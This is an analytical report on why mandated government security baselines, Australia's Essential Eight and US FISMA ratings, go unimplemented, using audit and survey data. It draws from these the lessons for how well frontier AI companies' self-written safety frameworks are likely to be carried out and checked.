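# Why mandated security baselines go unimplemented and what this predicts for AI safety commitments

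## What a security baseline and an AI safety framework require

Since 1 July 2022 the Australian government has required its departments, and the agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, to protect their computer systems with eight kinds of security measure, all to a stated standard. Three years later, 22 per cent of the 180 government bodies that answered an official survey reported that they had reached it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that also writes the government's technical security advice, gave Parliament this figure in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). The bodies assessed themselves, and the requirement applies to only 101 of them. But even if every body that reached the standard was among those 101, about 60 per cent of the bodies under the requirement had not.

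A set of measures like this is a security baseline, the minimum that every organisation in a defined group must have in place. Each measure in it, such as installing a software update within two weeks of its release, is a control. The implementation gap is the difference between what a rule or pledge requires and what is in place. There is a long record of these gaps in government because auditors look for them. The record is much shorter for the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies publish documents, which were voluntary until recently, about what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The government record is one of the few sources of evidence on how such commitments tend to turn out. The comparison depends on what each kind of document requires, and of whom.

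### From written rule to login screen

Australia's baseline, the Essential Eight, covers updating applications, updating operating systems, using multi-factor authentication, limiting administrator accounts, controlling which programs may run, restricting Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), tightening the settings of everyday software such as web browsers, and making regular backups. Multi-factor authentication requires users to give two or more proofs of identity when they log in, typically a password plus something they hold, so that a thief who has only the password cannot get in.

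That sounds like one measure. In ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, it is a list that grows with each level of the scheme:

| Level | Attacker in view | What multi-factor authentication must cover |
|---|---|---|
| One | Opportunists with widely available tools, looking for any victim | Chiefly logins by staff and customers to online services that hold sensitive data |
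| Two | Attackers who choose their targets and put some effort into phishing and into getting around weak authentication | Also staff logins to the organisation's own systems; staff must use methods that resist phishing and customers must have the option; staff must log, analyse and act on login events |
| Three | Attackers who adapt to one target and rely less on public tools | Also logins to data repositories; customers too must use methods that resist phishing; staff must analyse logs from internal servers and workstations |

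In phishing, an attacker lures a user to a fake login page. A code sent by text message does not protect against this, because the victim types it into the fake page and the attacker enters it on the real one within seconds. Security keys, smart cards and passkeys (cryptographic keys stored on a device) resist phishing because the user has no code to give away. So an agency that texts codes to its staff has multi-factor authentication in the usual sense but still fails Level Two. Earlier versions of the rule did not specify which authentication methods counted, and ASD found that some bodies had adopted weak ones, such as security questions.

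To get from the table to a working system, an agency has to find every place where people log in, issue the keys, enrol the users, deal with old software that doesn't support them, and have someone read the logs. ASD's *Example Essential Eight assessment test plan* (2025) contains twelve tests for what Level Two adds to this control. In one, an assessor watches an administrator log in and checks that the system requires a second proof of identity. In another, the assessor looks for support tickets or emails showing that staff responded to a sign of compromise. Five of the twelve cover whether staff analyse events, report incidents and follow the response plan, rather than how people log in. An agency has to keep doing this work every month after it has bought the keys.

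### Levels and substitutes

A maturity level is a step on a scale of how fully controls are in place. ASD's scale runs from Zero, for organisations that do not meet Level One, to Three, and the Australian rule requires Level Two. An organisation's overall level is that of its weakest strategy, so a body at Level Three on seven strategies and Level One on the eighth is at Level One overall. In 2025, 81 per cent of bodies reached Level Two on Office macros but only 34 per cent did on multi-factor authentication, so no more than 34 per cent could have reached it overall. Under ASD's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*, one ineffective control within a strategy is enough to lose the level. Some of the bodies that failed may have been close, but the overall percentage does not show how many.

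Levels also have meaning only within their own scheme. On 15 October 2026 ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight, the ASD Essentials, and told organisations to keep meeting their current obligations until regulators announce changes. Ratings under the old scheme will not convert to the new scoring (Lisay, 2026, *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over to ASD's new cyber*). Since ratings do not convert even between two schemes from the same agency, a "Level 2" in Australia does not convert to a "Level 2" in another country.

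Some systems cannot run a required control, usually because they are legacy IT, meaning ageing systems that their makers no longer fully support. The scheme then allows a compensating control, a substitute measure that gives equivalent protection. (The 22 per cent already includes bodies that relied on such substitutes.) ASD gives assessors two worked examples. In the first, an organisation has a low-risk server that it cannot patch. It plans to decommission the server within two months, makes a named person responsible for the risk and puts strong substitutes in place, and the assessor accepts the maturity level. In the second, an organisation finds a cloud service with multi-factor authentication switched off, decides that turning it on is not worth the effort or the complaints from users, and accepts the risk. The assessor refuses the level, because accepting a risk does not count as a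 compensating control. Exceptions need formal approval, which lasts no more than a year at a time.

### Whose word it is

Most evidence about compliance with the Essential Eight comes from self-assessment, in which an organisation reports whether it meets a requirement. Independent assurance is a check of that report by someone who does not answer to the organisation. ASD's model does not generally require independent certification, although a government directive, a regulator or a contract may. In the 2024–25 financial year, there were 180 survey responses, but ASD sent its own specialists to assess only seven high-priority bodies. ASD also scans government systems from the internet every quarter. These scans do not depend on self-reporting, but they can detect only what is visible from outside, such as a website's encryption, and not whether an administrator uses a security key.

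What an assessment measures matters as much as who carries it out. In February 2026, ASD (2026) published the 22 per cent figure alongside the finding that 92 per cent of entities were rated "Effective" overall under the government's wider protective security policy. Both figures can be right, because the wider policy also covers matters such as personnel and physical security, and its rating does not depend on the weakest of eight technical strategies. But a minister who saw only the 92 per cent figure would have a very different impression of the government's computer security from one who also saw the 22 per cent figure.

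### What an AI company's framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out how it will assess and address severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. In May 2024, companies made a joint promise to publish such frameworks, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR compared their frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

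The frameworks begin by setting out which risks they cover, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers' intentions, while Cohere's focuses on malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophe.

For each risk, most frameworks set one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company says stronger safeguards are required. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. Companies run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Some evaluations test the model with questions written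 by biologists, and others are trials that measure how much access to the model helps a novice.

A model over the threshold needs safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from it. The two main kinds protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and limit what users can do with the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at the next threshold, "Critical", needs them during development even if the company has no plans to release it. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release when safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

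A security baseline requires measures such as multi-factor authentication from the day the rule takes effect, regardless of any test result. The heavier duties in an AI framework start only when an evaluation shows that a model has reached a threshold, so a company has less to do if the evaluation underestimates the model. Testing therefore needs to draw out a model's full abilities, but by METR's count only seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to do this.

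AI safety frameworks are also worded more loosely than the security baseline. ASD gives organisations 48 hours to fix a critical flaw in an online service, a deadline that an outsider could check. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The contrast is only partial, since the Essential Eight also has some vague requirements, such as analysing logs "in a timely manner". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the ground that the science of assessing these risks is young and needs flexibility. That is a fair point about the science, but it does not make the promise any easier for outsiders to check.

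Companies mostly decide for themselves whether a threshold has been reached and whether a safeguard is good enough. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm, and the thresholds are based on those accounts. All twelve frameworks address accountability, but METR describes these passages as intentions to set up internal and external oversight.

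### Four roles

A security baseline and an AI safety framework each involve four roles: writing the rule, carrying it out, checking that it was carried out, and imposing a consequence if it wasn't.

In Australia, the bodies that write the security rules are clearly separate from the agencies that carry them out. The Department of Home Affairs issues the Protective Security Policy Framework, which makes the Essential Eight binding, and reviews it every year (*PSPF Annual Release*, 2026). The department also consults the bodies bound by the framework through the Government Security Committee, which endorsed the 2026 release. ASD writes the technical standard, and each agency implements it. The checking is less independent, because each agency largely reports on itself to ASD, its minister and Home Affairs. ASD's public report includes agencies that fall short only as part of a percentage. ASD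 does not name them because a list of weak agencies would help attackers. This is a sound reason, but anonymity also spares those agencies public embarrassment.

An AI company often holds the first three roles at once. It writes the thresholds, builds the safeguards, runs the evaluations and judges the results, sometimes with outside testers it has invited. It can also change the text, since all twelve frameworks provide for updates. Updates can be legitimate, as when ASD tightened its own standard in 2023 because attackers had improved. But a company that is about to miss its own threshold can rewrite it, which an Australian agency that cannot reach Level Two has no power to do. The consequences in the frameworks are mostly halting conditions, which the company would have to impose on itself. Laws in California and elsewhere have begun to add consequences from outside.

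### Three meanings of "implemented"

When officials and companies say they have "implemented" a requirement, they can mean that a policy has been published, that the measures are in place, or that the measures work.

ASD's ranking of evidence fits these stages rather well. A written policy, or an official's statement in an interview, is "poor" evidence of a control and shows little more than that a policy exists. A copy of a system's settings is "fair" evidence and a look at the live settings is "good"; both show whether the measure is in place. "Excellent" evidence comes from a simulated activity, such as trying to run a program that the system should block, and only a test like that shows whether the measure works. ASD's *Multi-factor authentication*, a template in which agencies document their setup, likewise comes with guidance that the blueprint does not itself achieve any maturity level.

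The same stages apply fairly well to AI. For example, a company publishes a framework with a threshold for biological weapons. When a model reaches the threshold, the company adds a filter for dangerous requests to every product that uses the model and tightens security around the weights. Skilled testers then spend weeks trying to get past the filter to find out whether it works. Completing one stage doesn't guarantee the next, since a company can publish a threshold and never build the filter, or build a filter that a patient amateur can talk their way around. California's legislators seem to have had this difference in mind, because the law that METR quotes requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, rather than only publish one.

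Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, made a similar distinction in Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). Ralston said that for nine years the question was whether an organisation had ticked the box, and that now it is "whether your security actually works". This is a little unfair to ASD, which already advised assessors in its guide to prefer live tests to paperwork, but it describes a system of self-reporting reasonably well.

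Every agency, contractor and AI company discussed below has to be judged by these three stages, but much of the evidence does not cover all three. METR's count of twelve frameworks is evidence that companies have published policies. The survey behind the 22 per cent figure is evidence about measures in place, but it relies on reports from the bodies that were supposed to implement them and does not test whether those measures would stop an attacker.

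## Australia's Essential Eight, 2013 to 2026

The survey behind the 22 per cent figure relies on self-reports from government bodies. Australia's national auditor has also checked some of those bodies itself for more than a decade. Its first findings date from when the rule required half as many measures.

In 2013 the Australian government told its departments and agencies to adopt four security strategies, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) had called the Top Four: controlling which programs may run, updating applications, updating operating systems, and limiting administrator accounts. In February 2017 ASD reissued its list of 37 strategies and recommended eight of them as a baseline. The Essential Eight kept the Top Four and added multi-factor authentication, restrictions on Office macros, tighter settings for everyday software, and regular backups. The government recommended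 the four additions but did not make them mandatory until July 2022.

### Audits of the first four strategies

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examines government bodies and reports to Parliament. In a 2021 report on the bodies under the mandate, ANAO reviewed its performance audits since 2014 and found that 24 per cent of the bodies it had audited complied with the Top Four. ANAO chooses which bodies to audit, so this is not an estimate for the whole government. But the figure is based on auditors' checks, made when the four strategies were already mandatory.

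ASD's survey reports exist because Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit asked in 2017 for a yearly report on the government's cybersecurity. The committee also asked the Auditor-General to consider auditing the agencies' self-assessments. A separate ANAO report in 2017–18 recommended that the three bodies in charge of the policy (ASD, the Attorney-General's Department and the Department of Home Affairs) work together to improve compliance. By 2021 they had produced more guidance, but when ANAO checked the Top Four at seven bodies that year, none had fully implemented all four.

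The 2021 audit also checked whether self-assessments were accurate. Three of the bodies had reported fully implementing at least one of the four strategies, and two were wrong about one strategy each. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had not fully restricted its administrator accounts. The Attorney-General's Department, which then ran the policy framework containing the rule, had not fully kept its operating systems up to date. The third body, the Future Fund, which manages a government investment fund, had reported accurately.

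Three bodies are too few to give an error rate. Honest mistakes are a plausible explanation, because ANAO found that the government's two maturity scales did not match well and asked for clearer guidance. It did not accuse anyone of lying. Most bodies were also willing to report bad news. In 2018–19, 72 per cent of those under the mandate said they had not fully implemented the cybersecurity policy. More troublingly, none of the three responsible bodies had a process for checking whether these reports were true.

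ANAO made 13 recommendations. The departments and agencies agreed to 11, most of which were to improve their own systems, plans or guidance. The Attorney-General's Department agreed only "in principle" to obtain assurance that self-assessments were accurate. ANAO had also concluded that the existing arrangements for ministers to hold agencies to account were too weak to drive improvement, and its last recommendation was for the government to strengthen the arrangements that hold bodies to account for mandatory requirements. All three responsible bodies answered "Noted" rather than agreeing, possibly because ANAO had addressed the recommendation to the government as a whole and officials felt they had no authority to accept it.

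### All eight strategies at Level Two

While the government was preparing to make all eight strategies mandatory, ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre tightened the controls and brought back a "level zero" for organisations with weaknesses in their overall security, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*. From 1 July 2022, the new mandate required Level Two on every strategy. In the first survey results after that change, 25 per cent of bodies had reached the required level (ASD, 2023). The share then fell to 15 per cent, according to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024), and rose to 22 per cent in 2025.

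The table gives the percentage of bodies at Level Two or higher on each strategy, from the 2025 report by ASD.

| Strategy | Mandatory since | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control which programs may run | 2013 | 57 | 36 | 48 |
| Update applications | 2013 | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| Update operating systems | 2013 | 46 | 51 | 62 |
| Limit administrator accounts | 2013 | 40 | 31 | 46 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 2022 | 54 | 23 | 34 |
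| Restrict Office macros | 2022 | 64 | 68 | 81 |
| Tighten settings of everyday software | 2022 | 48 | 37 | 49 |
| Regular backups | 2022 | 70 | 59 | 67 |
| **All eight** | 2022 | 25 | 15 | 22 |

These figures cover both bodies that must comply and bodies that need not. The survey is meant to cover the whole Australian government, which had 194 entities in June 2025, but only 102 of them fall under the mandate. The others are government companies and legally separate corporations, which the government only encourages to take part. ASD does not publish separate results for the two groups, so the pass rate among bodies under the mandate could be well above or well below 22 per cent.

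With that caution, the four strategies that became mandatory in 2013 averaged lower in 2025 (53 per cent) than the four that became mandatory in 2022 (58 per cent), despite nine more years of obligation. The older strategies may be harder to implement. To control which programs may run, an agency has to identify every program its staff legitimately need, whereas it can block most macros with a central setting. Even so, after twelve years of the mandate, no more than 62 per cent of bodies had reached Level Two on any of the original four.

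#### The harder standard of November 2023

ASD attributes the fall in 2024 to its revision of the standard in November 2023. That explanation is convincing for multi-factor authentication, where the share dropped from 54 to 23 per cent. The weak methods that some bodies had used, including biometrics and "trusted signals", no longer counted. Customers had also been able to opt out easily and use only a password. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model changes* (2025) removed that option for online services that store sensitive customer data, even at Level One.

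ASD also tightened its rules on which programs can run. Attackers increasingly use legitimate tools already on a computer instead of bringing in malicious software. Microsoft publishes a list of such tools for organisations to block, and ASD moved the requirement to apply this list from Level Three down to Level Two. A body at Level Two that had not yet applied the list lost that rating without changing anything on its systems. ASD told bodies to prioritise backups by how much their work depends on the data, and ratings fell for those that had backed up only what they considered "important" data.

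Chris Horlyck, who heads cybersecurity resilience at the Australian Cyber Security Centre, has confirmed that the shifting levels made organisations' security appear to worsen when it had not (iTnews, *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*).

The revision does not explain every change in the table. ASD also changed the deadlines for installing updates, yet the shares for both updating strategies rose in 2024. The proportion of government entities that responded grew too, from 87 per cent in 2023 to 94 per cent in 2024 and 2025. If the government had about 190 entities in 2023, then roughly 41 passed that year, 27 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, so nearly as many would have passed in 2025 as in 2023, despite the harder standard.

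The revision also can't explain why so few bodies complied before it. In the 2023 results, which predate the revision, 75 per cent of the bodies that answered were already below Level Two, a year after the mandate took effect.

### Who passes under the weakest-strategy rule

A body must reach Level Two on all eight strategies to pass, so this scoring rule might explain some of the low overall score. The results for each strategy let readers check how much.

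Suppose first that the strategies were independent, meaning that a body's success on one said nothing about its chances on the others. The expected share that passes all eight is then the product of the eight shares:

0.48 × 0.56 × 0.62 × 0.46 × 0.34 × 0.81 × 0.49 × 0.67 ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7 per cent, or about one body out of 180. At the other extreme, if every body that managed the hardest strategy also managed all the others, the overall share would reach its maximum, which is the lowest single share. In 2025 that was 34 per cent, for multi-factor authentication.

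| Year | If independent (%) | Actual (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 25 | 40 |
| 2024 | 0.1 | 15 | 23 |
| 2025 | 0.7 | 22 | 34 |

The results are much closer to the ceiling than to the results expected if passing each strategy were independent of passing the others. In each of the three years, a little under two-thirds of the bodies that passed the hardest strategy passed all of them. Success is therefore concentrated in a fairly small group of bodies that do well on every strategy.

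Most of the bodies that did not reach Level Two on all eight strategies fell well short. Adding up the share of bodies at Level Two on each strategy in 2025 gives an average of 4.4 strategies per body. About a fifth of bodies reached it on all eight, so the others averaged only 3.4.

Subtracting the 22 per cent of bodies that passed overall from each strategy's pass rate gives the share that passed that strategy but did not pass overall. That share is 12 per cent of all bodies for multi-factor authentication (34 minus 22), 24 per cent for administrator accounts, 26 per cent for the control of programs and 27 per cent for software settings. A body that failed only one strategy must have passed at least three of these four. The four shares add up to 89, and a third of 89 is about 30, so at most 30 per cent of all bodies were one strategy short and at least 48 per cent were short by two or more.

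This suggests looking for causes that affect a whole organisation, such as its budget, the skill of its security staff, the age of its systems, or whether its executives care. A fix aimed at one strategy would have a limited effect. Even if every body had achieved Level Two on multi-factor authentication in 2025, at most 46 per cent could have achieved it on all eight strategies, because only 46 per cent had achieved it for administrator accounts.

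The pattern could also come from generous marking, because the bodies assessed themselves. A body that marks itself generously on one strategy probably does so on the others, which would produce the same cluster of bodies that pass everything. The survey results fit both explanations, and given what ANAO found in 2021, it would be unwise to rule out generous marking.

### How 92 per cent were "Effective"

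The higher figure, 92 per cent, comes from the government's yearly compliance report on the Protective Security Policy Framework. In that report, 79 per cent of bodies also had an "Effective" rating for technology security, which includes cybersecurity, according to ASD's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*. The technology security rating is more comparable to the Essential Eight than the overall rating is, and 79 per cent is still more than three times the 22 per cent figure.

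Part of the difference arises because only the roughly 100 bodies under the framework have to file the compliance report, whereas the survey also includes government companies and corporations. But that cannot explain all of it. Twenty-two per cent of the 180 survey responses is about 40 bodies. Even if all 40 were under the framework, at least 40 of the roughly 80 framework bodies with an "Effective" rating for technology security would still have been below the level the framework requires.

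The rest of the difference must come from what the two exercises measure. The compliance report uses a new model that rates how far a body complies with the framework's requirements. The Essential Eight is only one part of these, so a body can evidently be rated "Effective" by doing well enough on the rest. ASD warned in its report to Parliament that the two sets of results might differ because they use different assessment models. The warning is fair, but "Effective" is still an odd rating for a body that has not met a mandatory security baseline.

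### The reasons that bodies give

Old technology is the obstacle the survey documents best. In 2025, 59 per cent of bodies told ASD that legacy IT had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71 per cent in 2024. When ASD asked bodies for the most significant reason they still used such systems, the two most common answers were a lack of dedicated funding and the lack of a viable replacement, which together made up 64 per cent of answers.

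Legacy IT is a real barrier, but it cannot explain every failure. In 2025, 41 per cent of bodies did not report it as a barrier, and only 22 per cent of all bodies passed. At least 19 per cent of bodies, about 34, therefore failed without reporting legacy IT as a barrier.

The evidence on money is also mixed. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reported that 49 per cent of bodies named limits on funding, resources or capability among their security risks in the 2024–25 compliance report. Yet 91 per cent of bodies in ASD's survey had planned work to improve their security, and 83 per cent of those, or about three-quarters of all bodies surveyed, had funded it. The funding may have been too small, or it may have paid for something other than replacing old systems. The survey does not show how much funding any body had or needed.

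These reasons are also self-reported, and it is easier for a body to tell ASD that it had no money than that nobody made the work a priority. When asked about legacy IT, at most 18 per cent chose "lack of prioritisation".

In 2025, 82 per cent of them had a cybersecurity strategy and 90 per cent had a plan for responding to incidents. But only 45 per cent trained administrators and other users with special access at least once a year, down from 51 per cent the year before. Writing documents seems to be much easier than changing what people and systems do.

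ANAO's financial audits suggest that known weaknesses can persist for years. These audits cover the computer systems that produce agencies' accounts, not the Essential Eight, and they include some bodies outside the mandate, such as the Reserve Bank. The *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2026), which covers 27 of the largest government bodies, reported 86 open findings, down from 118 a year earlier. Of the 86, 61 concerned IT controls, and 43 per cent of the 86 had been open for two years or more. Unlike ASD's survey, these audits name each body and list its findings.

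### The Department of Parliamentary Services

In June 2026 ANAO published *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services*, an audit of the department that runs the Australian Parliament's computer network, which has 4,817 users and 10,951 devices such as laptops and phones. The department had good reason to take security seriously after a high-profile cyber incident in 2019, but seven years later its implementation of seven of the eight strategies was below the required standard. ANAO rated its baseline "partly effective".

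The main problem was the department's use of compensating controls, which are substitutes for the original controls. ASD (2025) advises organisations to monitor and review them regularly. The department was relying on them "without adequate coverage of all systems", in ANAO's words, which left any system they didn't cover with neither the original control nor a substitute. It was also not properly managing the risks from weaknesses it already knew about.

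Many of the audit findings reported in IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* concern basic administration. The department had not finished identifying and documenting its key systems, and its inventories of important information, equipment and risks were out of date. It had no single, complete register of known risks. This helps explain the coverage problem, since staff can hardly confirm that a substitute protects every system if they have no full list.

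The department's oversight was too weak to catch this. An Information Security Working Group was supposed to coordinate security with the rest of the department's work, but it did not meet once in the 12 months that ANAO examined. Some key security policies were incomplete or lacked the department's Security Committee's approval. The department also accepted risks above its own stated tolerance when it approved new systems. High turnover among IT staff over the previous 18 months made these problems harder to manage.

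The department tested its controls for its most recent self-assessment, in 2024–25, but little evidence supported the earlier ones. For years, the government relied on reports like the earlier ones without verifying them.

The department is atypical because its users include members of parliament and their staff, and ANAO found that it had limited ability to apply controls to some of the people it serves. A parliamentary IT manager cannot order a senator to use a security key the way a department head can order an employee to. A single audit is also weak evidence of how common these failures are. But the case shows that a body can fall short for reasons unrelated to legacy IT, such as a working group that never meets.

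The department agreed with all of the findings and both recommendations, according to Cyber Daily's *Australia's Department of Parliamentary Services has only "partly effective" cyber security stature* (2026). ANAO had asked it to review its governance and risk assessments and to carry out a prioritised program to comply with the framework. The department said it had already begun a comprehensive review in December 2025. It had also secured funding in the 2026–27 Budget for a project that it said would "address critical cyber, information security and operational resilience risks", as Information Age's *Parliament House fails key cyber benchmarks* reported. In October 2026, iTnews' *Parliamentary Information and Cyber Resilience upgrade has $40m budget* put the sum at A$40 million. Lack of money is no longer the obvious obstacle, although funding alone will not ensure that a working group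 meets.

### The end of the single score

The 2026 survey report is due by the end of the year, according to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight*. As of early December, the latest available figure was still the 22 per cent for 30 June 2025.

This series may not have many more results. Horlyck said in June 2026 that ASD would probably begin to phase out the Essential Eight in about 12 months and retire it in 24. Its replacement, the ASD Essentials, sets outcomes and gives organisations more freedom in how to reach them. According to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organisations will report a separate maturity rating for each area.

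This should fix a fault in the old scheme. ASD will be able to respond to a new kind of attack without appearing to demote every agency that has not caught up, and a body that is weak in one area will still get credit for the others. But without an overall level, Parliament will find it harder to tell how many bodies meet the whole baseline. Judging whether an agency has achieved an outcome also takes more skill than checking whether it has installed a particular control. Ralston, of the Australian Computer Society, warned in Information Age that the new guidance would be only as good as the people who carry it out, and that those people are scarce. The government's program has just over 400 registered assessors, who serve large businesses as well as government.

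## United States agencies: annual security ratings and the event-logging deadline

Most Australian government bodies assess their own security, and the national auditor checks only some of them. In the United States, federal law requires an annual independent evaluation of every agency, but inspectors still find that most large agencies fall short.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each executive branch agency to develop, document and implement a security programme for the whole organisation, including systems that contractors run for it. Agencies must follow standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, binding directives in which the Department of Homeland Security orders specific fixes, and policies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also oversees their budgets. The Act has no short list of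 measures like the Essential Eight.

Each agency's inspector general, who works inside the agency but independently of its managers, evaluates the programme. Under a 2002 law, inspectors determined whether the agency complied, largely by answering yes-or-no questions such as whether it had trained its staff in security. The 2014 law also required them to judge whether the programme was effective. The inspectors' council, CIGIE, describes this change in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024).

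### How an inspector arrives at a rating

Inspectors use a scale of five maturity levels, and OMB counts Level 4 as effective.

| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | Staff react to problems as they arise, without formal policies |
| 2 | Defined | The agency has written policies, but staff do not follow them consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks good measures of whether they work |
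| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency collects such measures and makes changes because of them |
| 5 | Optimized | Good practice is routine, and the agency keeps updating it as threats change |

Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond roughly to the three meanings of "implemented": on paper, in place and working.

An inspector rates between 20 and 57 points, depending on the year, and combines them into ratings for five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering from them. Until 2022 the most common level decided the result. According to CIGIE, an agency with three points at Level 2 and four at Level 4 in one area of security was rated Level 4 in that area. Under Australia's weakest-strategy rule it would have been rated Level 2. In 2023 inspectors switched to averages, which would give the same agency about 3.1.

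The number of agencies rated effective depends heavily on the scoring rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compiled the ratings of the 23 largest civilian agencies in *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024). Inspectors rated eight of them effective in the 2022 fiscal year, but only one, the General Services Administration, had reached at least Level 4 in all five functions. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was rated effective despite scoring Level 2 for identifying risks.

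### Results from 2017 to 2025

No more than eight agencies were rated effective in any year from 2017 to 2022. GAO had earlier found that the share rated effective stayed between 22 and 30 per cent from 2017 to 2020. Five agencies were rated effective in 2021 and eight in both 2022 and 2023, according to OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024). GAO's figures leave out the Defense Department, which classifies its results.

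Small agencies are rated effective much more often. In 2023 inspectors evaluated 84 agencies, and CIGIE put the effective share at about 60 per cent. Since only eight of the 24 large agencies were effective, about 70 per cent of the 60 small ones must have been. CIGIE plausibly suggests that large agencies struggle because they consist of many separate divisions. However, the underlying scores were close over the four years to 2023, when small agencies averaged between 3.0 and 3.5 on the five functions and large ones between 2.8 and 3.6. Part of the difference in ratings probably comes from leniency, since inspectors may accept less than Level 4 if, for example, a small agency has simple systems and a higher level would cost more than it is worth.

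The 23 civilian agencies look even better in OMB's scores, which are out of 100 and based mainly on figures from the agencies' own chief information officers. In 2023 the average was 87, and 12 agencies scored above 90, up from one the year before. Inspectors rated only eight large agencies effective that year, so at least four of the 12 agencies that scored above 90 had programmes that their own inspectors considered ineffective. As with Australia's "Effective" ratings, the two sets of ratings measure different things, and the higher ones rely more on self-reporting.

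Hands-on tests are rarer. In fiscal 2022, 13 of the 23 agencies had a red team, a group that imitates attackers, and red teams tested 318 of the agencies' 6,218 systems, or 5 per cent (GAO). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, also examines systems the government considers especially valuable. In 2023 it carried out 37 assessments and made 349 findings, an average of more than nine each. The most common findings concerned patching, followed by software that its maker no longer supported. Finding these problems in some of the government's most important systems suggests that the others have them too.

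Reports on individual agencies for 2024 and 2025 are mixed. Health and Human Services was again rated "not effective" in 2024, according to Fox's *OIG again deems HHS' infosec program ineffective* (OIG stands for office of inspector general). The Small Business Administration fell below the standard for effective controls in nine of ten areas in 2025 and had slipped back in three of them, according to SBA OIG's *Report 26-10* (2026). USAID OIG's *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program Through April 14, 2025* gave that agency a good rating for part of the year. DoW OIG's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) made recommendations for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, but gave no overall rating. These four cases are too few to show whether the government-wide share has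 changed.

### Effective at Level 3

In 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Education were both rated Level 3 in all five functions. The EPA's inspector general called the agency's programme effective, but Education's inspector general did not say the same of its programme.

In GAO's data for 2021, Energy, Justice, Labor, the Interior and the Treasury, like Education, scored at least as high as the EPA in every function and higher in at least one, yet they were rated "not effective" and the EPA "effective". Justice and Labor were each at Level 4 for both protecting systems and responding to attacks. In 2022 the EPA stayed at Level 3 in every function and was again rated effective, while Energy, the Interior and the Treasury again scored at least as high and were again rated not effective.

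The EPA's inspector did not necessarily break the rules, because OMB's guidance allows inspectors to consider an agency's mission, resources and particular challenges, provided they justify a departure from Level 4 on grounds of risk. An agency that regulates pollution may need less protection than one that collects taxes. But a reader who sees only "effective" or "not effective" cannot tell whether an agency has better security or an inspector who makes more allowances. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) records that the EPA has since reached Level 4 overall, for fiscal 2024, which removes the doubt in its case.

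GAO recommended in March 2022 that OMB work with Homeland Security and the inspectors' council to create a more precise scale for the overall rating. OMB refused to create another scale. In a letter of 5 December 2023, its director wrote that the existing one did not lack precision, was a strong tool for judging agencies' programmes, and left room for context and nuance.

This defence has some merit, because five levels across five functions give a detailed picture and a rigid cut-off would ignore real differences between agencies. But GAO replied that it objected to the overall verdict, which has only two values, and not to the five levels. The letter did not really answer that objection. OMB seems to recognise some of the problem, since its 2023 report "strongly encourages" inspectors to base their verdicts on the five levels. The switch to averages in 2023 also made the calculation more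 informative, although inspectors kept their discretion.

### What the inspectors blame

GAO asked the inspectors general of all 24 large agencies, including Defense, to what extent each of five common problems had made their agency's programme ineffective. In Australia, by contrast, the bodies that had failed gave their own reasons.

| Cause | Significant factor | Somewhat a factor | Not a factor | Not applicable |
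|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management accountability | 7 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Limited resources | 4 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Workforce | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Unclear management roles | 3 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Federated systems | 4 | 5 | 13 | 2 |

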